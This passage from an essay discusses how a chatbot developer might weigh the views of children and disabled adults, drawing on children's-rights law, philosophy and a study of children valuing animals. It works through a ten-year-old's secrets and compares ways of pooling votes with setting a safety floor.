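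Millum also rejects the inference from an adult's rights to a child's. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he would refuse tomorrow. We therefore can't work out what we owe a child today from her future decisions alone. In *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that the sound claims people make in the name of a right to an open future rest on the child's interests or on other, less disputed rights.

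A developer can accept this criticism and still protect children, but it has to name the interest it is protecting, such as not being hit or not having a childhood confession resurface at a job interview. Otherwise, "keeping her future open" could justify almost any restriction. That argument also barely applies to a man with dementia, because he is unlikely to become better able to choose.

### A voice that grows with maturity

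Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form a view the right to express it on matters that affect them. Adults must give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The convention is the most widely accepted standard for listening to children, though it places this duty on governments, not companies, and the United States has not ratified it.

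*The right of the child to be heard* (2009), General Comment 12 of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, interprets the article as setting no minimum age. The committee says that adults should presume a child can form a view instead of asking her to prove it, and that she doesn't need to understand every aspect of the matter. Adults must also recognise play, body language, facial expressions, drawing and painting as ways in which very young children show what they understand and prefer. Disabled children should have whatever means of communication they need. The methods in earlier sections, from storyboards to picture cards, are therefore ways to fulfil this right.

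Laura Lundy, who works on children's rights at Queen's University Belfast, objected to summaries of the article such as "pupil voice" because they leave out part of the duty. *'Voice' is not enough* (2007) introduced her four conditions, which a developer could apply to a rule on secrets:

| Condition | What it requires | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A safe and inclusive opportunity to form and express a view | Ask children when their parents aren't in the room |
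| Voice | Help to express the view in a medium the child chooses | Offer drawings, cards or a demonstration as well as questions |
| Audience | Adults who listen | Have the staff who write the specification meet the children |
| Influence | Adults who act on the view where appropriate | Change the rule, or explain to the children why it stays the same |

Lundy points out that the phrase about age and maturity applies only to influence, so a 4-year-old has the same right as a 14-year-old to express a view, even if adults give the younger child's view less weight. Lundy's conditions describe the quality of participation, whereas Hart's ladder ranks its forms.

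The strongest argument for graduated weight is that children mature gradually, so an all-or-nothing rule will treat many of them badly. English medical law comes closer to such a rule than Article 12 does. Since the *Gillick* case in the 1980s, a child under 16 has been able to consent to treatment if she fully understands what it involves. Under Article 12, a child who falls short of that standard can still influence the decision.

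But it is hard to say what giving her view a weight of one half would mean when the adults must either tell her mother or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the right to be heard as a substitute for the right to choose, so the child can only try to persuade whoever decides. Some of the critics quoted in *Committee on the Rights of the Child and Article 12* find Article 12 ambiguous, and one asks what "to be heard" means.

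The seriousness of a decision can also count against a child twice. A serious decision requires more maturity, so her view gets less weight, and it gives adults a stronger reason to insist on what they think is best. She is therefore most likely to be overruled on the questions that affect her most. This may be right when her life is at risk, but a developer should notice the double counting.

The committee wants adults to assess maturity case by case and says that age alone can't determine how much a view matters. This is hard to apply to chatbots, because one specification covers millions of children and the developer may know only an estimated age for each. The specification could instead vary a child's influence by subject, giving her more control over choices she can easily reverse.

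The committee also requires decision makers to tell the child the outcome and explain how they considered her view. A developer could make that explanation easier to believe by publishing both the final rule and the draft it wrote before consulting children. If nothing had changed after several consultations, children would have good reason to doubt that their views carried any weight.

### Equal standing

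Some philosophers go further and argue that children should have the same rights as adults. These child liberationists point out that nobody tests adults before letting them vote or make foolish decisions, and that many adults would fail a demanding test. Some add that adults keep children incapable by giving them so few chances to choose.

The liberationist Howard Cohen suggested in 1980 that children could borrow the abilities they lack from adult advisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the child has to follow the advice, the adviser is really choosing, and if she is free to ignore it, she is no better protected than before. This reply seems hasty, because adults don't have to obey their lawyers but often decide better after talking to them.

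John Wall, a philosopher at Rutgers University, applies the idea of equal standing to elections. In *Give Children the Vote* (2021), he argues that democracies govern worse when they shut out the experience of a large part of the population. He proposes giving everyone a vote from birth, which a parent or guardian would cast as a proxy until the child claimed it.

A vote on a chatbot's rules is more like an election than a decision about surgery. One child's mistake would barely affect the result, so there is less reason to demand proof that each child is competent. But letting parents vote for their children could increase the parents' influence more than the children's. Suppose a community has 80 adults and 20 children, and 25 of the adults are the children's parents. The parents have 31% of the votes if only adults vote, and 45% if they also vote for their children. On a rule about keeping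 secrets from parents, the extra votes would go to the people who want to know the secrets. Parents also often misjudge what their children would say.

Wall's proposal limits this problem for a ten-year-old who knows she can claim her vote and feels free to do so, but it helps less with a four-year-old, or with someone with a profound disability who may never claim their vote.

### What the person would want on reflection

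A developer could also look beyond what people say now to what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The political philosopher John Rawls thought a guardian should choose for a child as the child would if she had reached the age of reason and were deciding rationally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

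These proposals are appealing because they start from people's own values but don't treat every mistake as a considered view. A child who confides in a chatbot only because she thinks it can't share what she says is an easy case, since an interviewer can correct her and ask again.

It is much harder to work out what she would want as an adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the adult she becomes depends on the choices that others make for her now. She may later be glad that the chatbot told her parents about her doubts if they raise her in their religion, and horrified if they don't. It is also hard to imagine a grown-up version of the girl as she is today, because once we remove her childish beliefs and wishes, it is unclear how much of her remains or what should replace them.

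Experiences that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative make the problem worse. They teach us things we couldn't have learned any other way, and they also change what we care about. Before having a child, for example, a woman can't fully know what parenthood will be like for her or what she will value afterwards. Growing up seems to involve many such changes, so there is no single later self to consult.

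Yudkowsky's focus on agreement is a partial reply. Whatever upbringing the girl has, nearly every adult she might become would wish someone had stopped a person who was hitting her. These possible adults would disagree much more about religion. The method therefore gives clear answers mainly on questions where other positions do too. It is also easy to abuse, because a company that ignores a child can always claim that she will thank it later.

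### Disabled adults

The most relevant part of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a separate UN treaty, is also Article 12. It gives disabled adults the same legal capacity as everyone else and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. In supported decision-making, someone the person trusts might explain the options, give her more time or help her tell others what she has decided, but the decision remains hers.

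Sometimes nobody can establish what a person wants, even after considerable effort. In 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities said that decisions in such cases should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgement of the person's best interests. Suppose a man who doesn't speak covers his ears whenever a talking assistant reminds him to drink. Staff who considered only his best interests might leave it on because the reminders keep him healthy. Staff who tried to interpret his preferences would more likely turn it off and remind him with a light or a glass of water.

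The argument for this standard is that other people have long used "best interests" to run disabled people's lives as they thought fit. Asking what the man wants at least directs their attention to him. But critics doubt that the standard always gives an answer. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that will and preferences can conflict, where "will" means a person's deeper and more lasting commitments. A man with dementia may always have wanted his daughter to know if he missed his tablets, but now insist it is none of her business. In such cases, Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the values people had before they developed dementia, while Rebecca Dresser defended the interests they have now.

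Other critics object to the committee's view that nobody should ever decide on another adult's behalf. In 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned that a complete ban on such decisions could deprive people with severe mental illness of their health, liberty or even lives. An interpretation can also express the interpreter's own wishes, as the messages in facilitated communication did, so staff have another reason to record what the man does as well as what they think it means.

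The rules change at 18. The disability convention keeps a disabled child's best interests as a primary consideration and gives the child's views due weight according to age and maturity, on an equal basis with other children. Adults have the right to make their own decisions, with support. A 17-year-old with an intellectual disability therefore gains that right within a year, although she may have changed very little. A chatbot would serve her badly if it dropped her familiar settings on her 18th birthday.

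### Wanting less because one has had less

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. A woman who has spent 30 years in a residential home where staff open her letters may say that she doesn't mind if they read her conversations with a chatbot. Her answer counts as much as anyone else's if she has a say in the decision, but it is weaker evidence of what is good for her, because she may never have known what privacy is like.

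But this reasoning can become an excuse to dismiss whatever disabled people say. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the use of adaptive preferences to explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. In the European study of children with cerebral palsy, parents rated most areas of their children's lives lower than the children did, but the gap doesn't show that the children had merely lowered their hopes.

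It would be fairer for staff to leave the woman's conversations private for a month, so that she has something to compare, and then ask her again. If she had come to enjoy the privacy, her first answer probably reflected her lack of experience with it. If she still didn't mind staff reading her conversations, there would be much less reason to discount her view. People without disabilities adapt too. A teenager whose parents have always tracked her phone may see nothing odd in a chatbot that reports to them, and adults may have grown used to companies collecting their data.

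### The ten-year-old's secrets

To compare the positions, suppose the ten-year-old tells a chatbot three secrets and asks it to tell nobody. She has bought a scarf for her mother's birthday, she no longer believes in her family's religion, and her friend's brother hits her friend.

| Position | Rule for the chatbot | Her doubts about religion | Her friend's brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of interests | Keep a secret unless silence could do serious or lasting harm | Keep them, because telling her parents could cost her a choice | Alert an adult who can help |
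| Graduated voice | Follow her wishes more closely as she matures, and explain any exception | Probably keep them | Alert an adult, but ask her first who it should be |
| Equal standing | Treat her secrets like an adult user's | Keep them | Alert someone only if the chatbot would do so for an adult |
| Views on reflection | Do what her possible later selves would agree on | No clear answer | Alert an adult |
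| Supported decision-making | Help her to decide, then follow her decision | Keep them if she still wants to | Help her to tell someone, and override her only where it would override any other user |

The last row takes an approach that the disability convention reserves for adults and applies it to a child. Under all five rules, the chatbot would keep the scarf secret, and three of them clearly call for an alert about the brother. A developer can therefore write much of its own rule without deciding which of the five is right. Under any of them, it also has good reason to tell the girl beforehand which secrets the chatbot won't keep, because otherwise she can't decide sensibly what to confide.

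Her doubts about religion are a harder case. Under the children's convention, parents also have a right to guide a child in religion, in a way that suits her developing abilities. Her parents can ask her what she thinks, and she can choose what to tell them. A chatbot that reported her doubts would take that choice away and probably teach her not to discuss such things with anyone. Keeping her doubts secret seems the better rule, even though her parents have a legitimate interest in them and could say that they can't guide her without knowing what she thinks.

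### Where children and adults disagree

Including children would matter less if they gave the same answers as adults, but on at least one moral question they don't. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. The boats carried between one and 100 people, dogs or pigs, and participants could also say that they couldn't decide.

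| One person against one animal | Saved the person | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Given one person or 100 dogs, 71% of the children chose to save the dogs and 61% of the adults chose to save the person. The abstract says that "almost all" adults chose the person over even 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.

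The researchers combined each participant's choices into a score, where 0 meant valuing people and animals equally and about 15 meant always putting people first. When the animals were dogs, the children averaged 0.2 and the adults 9.9. Among the children, older ones did not score significantly higher than younger ones.

Wilks and colleagues checked several other explanations. Some children might have picked the boat with more in it, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those who seemed to do this, such as children who saved ten plates over one person. Children might also have been expressing fondness for dogs rather than a moral judgement, so a second experiment asked 61 children aged 7 to 9 and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The children's average score with dogs rose to 1.7, still far below the adults' 10.7.

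The results have limits. The children were mostly white, English-speaking and from cities. A research assistant questioned them in person, while the adults answered online. Children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured dogs more in the first experiment. All the choices were imaginary, and children might well choose differently if someone they loved were in one of the boats.

The results also don't show whether children or adults are right. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adults have partly learned from society to rank humans so far above animals, but people also learn from society that slavery is wrong, so learning a view this way doesn't make it mistaken. It would help to know the children's reasons. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) suggest that children may care less about species itself, or may give less weight to differences in mental ability. The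 distinction would matter to a developer looking for evidence about how an AI should treat animals, but one who had promised children a say would have to count their answers whatever the reason.

### Pooling, separate rules and a safety floor

Suppose a company lets 900 adults and 100 children vote on what its chatbot should do when a message suggests that a user is in trouble. Under rule A, the chatbot immediately alerts the user's emergency contact. Under rule B, it first asks the user who should know. An adult's contact is a friend or partner they have chosen, while a child's is a parent. Rule A gets 80% of the adults' votes and 30% of the children's.

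If the company pools the votes, rule A wins with 75% of them, from 720 adults and 30 children. The company could truthfully announce that it had consulted children and that three-quarters of participants backed rule A, although 70% of the children had rejected it. For rule B to win, children would have to make up more than 60% of the voters, or each child's vote would have to count as more than 13.5 adult votes.

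The company has at least two alternatives. It could give each age group the rule that most of its members chose. Or it could set a minimum safety requirement, such as an immediate alert whenever someone's life is at risk, and let each child choose between the rules in all other cases.

| Arrangement | Voters who get the rule they chose | Children who get the rule they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | 750 of 1,000 | 30 of 100 |
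| Rule A for adults, rule B for children | 790 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 |
| Rule A for adults, a floor and individual choice for children | 820 of 1,000, above the floor | 100 of 100, above the floor |

Pooling has the advantage of treating every vote equally. But Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify to the losing side if its members have a chance of winning on other questions. A group that always makes up 10% of the vote and often disagrees with the rest will seldom win. A company that pools votes should at least publish the results for each age group.

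A separate rule for children avoids that problem but creates others. The company has to know which users are children, and ChatGPT failed to recognise some testers as children even though they told it they were 13. The 30 children who wanted rule A would also not get it. They may have wanted it because they would rather have a parent told than have to decide in the middle of a crisis. Children's ages also vary widely, so if most of the voters were 15, their majority would impose its rule on seven-year-olds, just as adults had imposed theirs on children.

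The safety floor seems the best of the three for a rule about secrets, because one child's choice to have her parents alerted doesn't prevent another from choosing to be asked first. Many children would never open the settings, and some couldn't understand them, so they need a default. The vote among children their own age would be a reasonable way to choose it. A parent could also stand over a child while she chose, so the company would have to decide whether parents may see or change the setting.

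How much children can decide then depends almost entirely on how high the floor is. If the chatbot alerts a parent whenever a child mentions being sad, children have little left to choose. Where to set the floor is mainly a question of evidence, and doctors and child protection workers know a great deal about it. Children know some things that these experts may not, such as what happened at home after the last alert. The company could also test two floors and compare how many children get help. Alerting parents more readily might catch more emergencies at first but lead children to stop mentioning them.

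Individual choice won't work when everyone has to live with the same result. A rescue robot that can reach only one of two boats can't satisfy both the adults who want it to save the person in one and the children who want it to save the dogs in the other. Someone has to decide how much the children's votes count, even if the decision is that they don't count at all.
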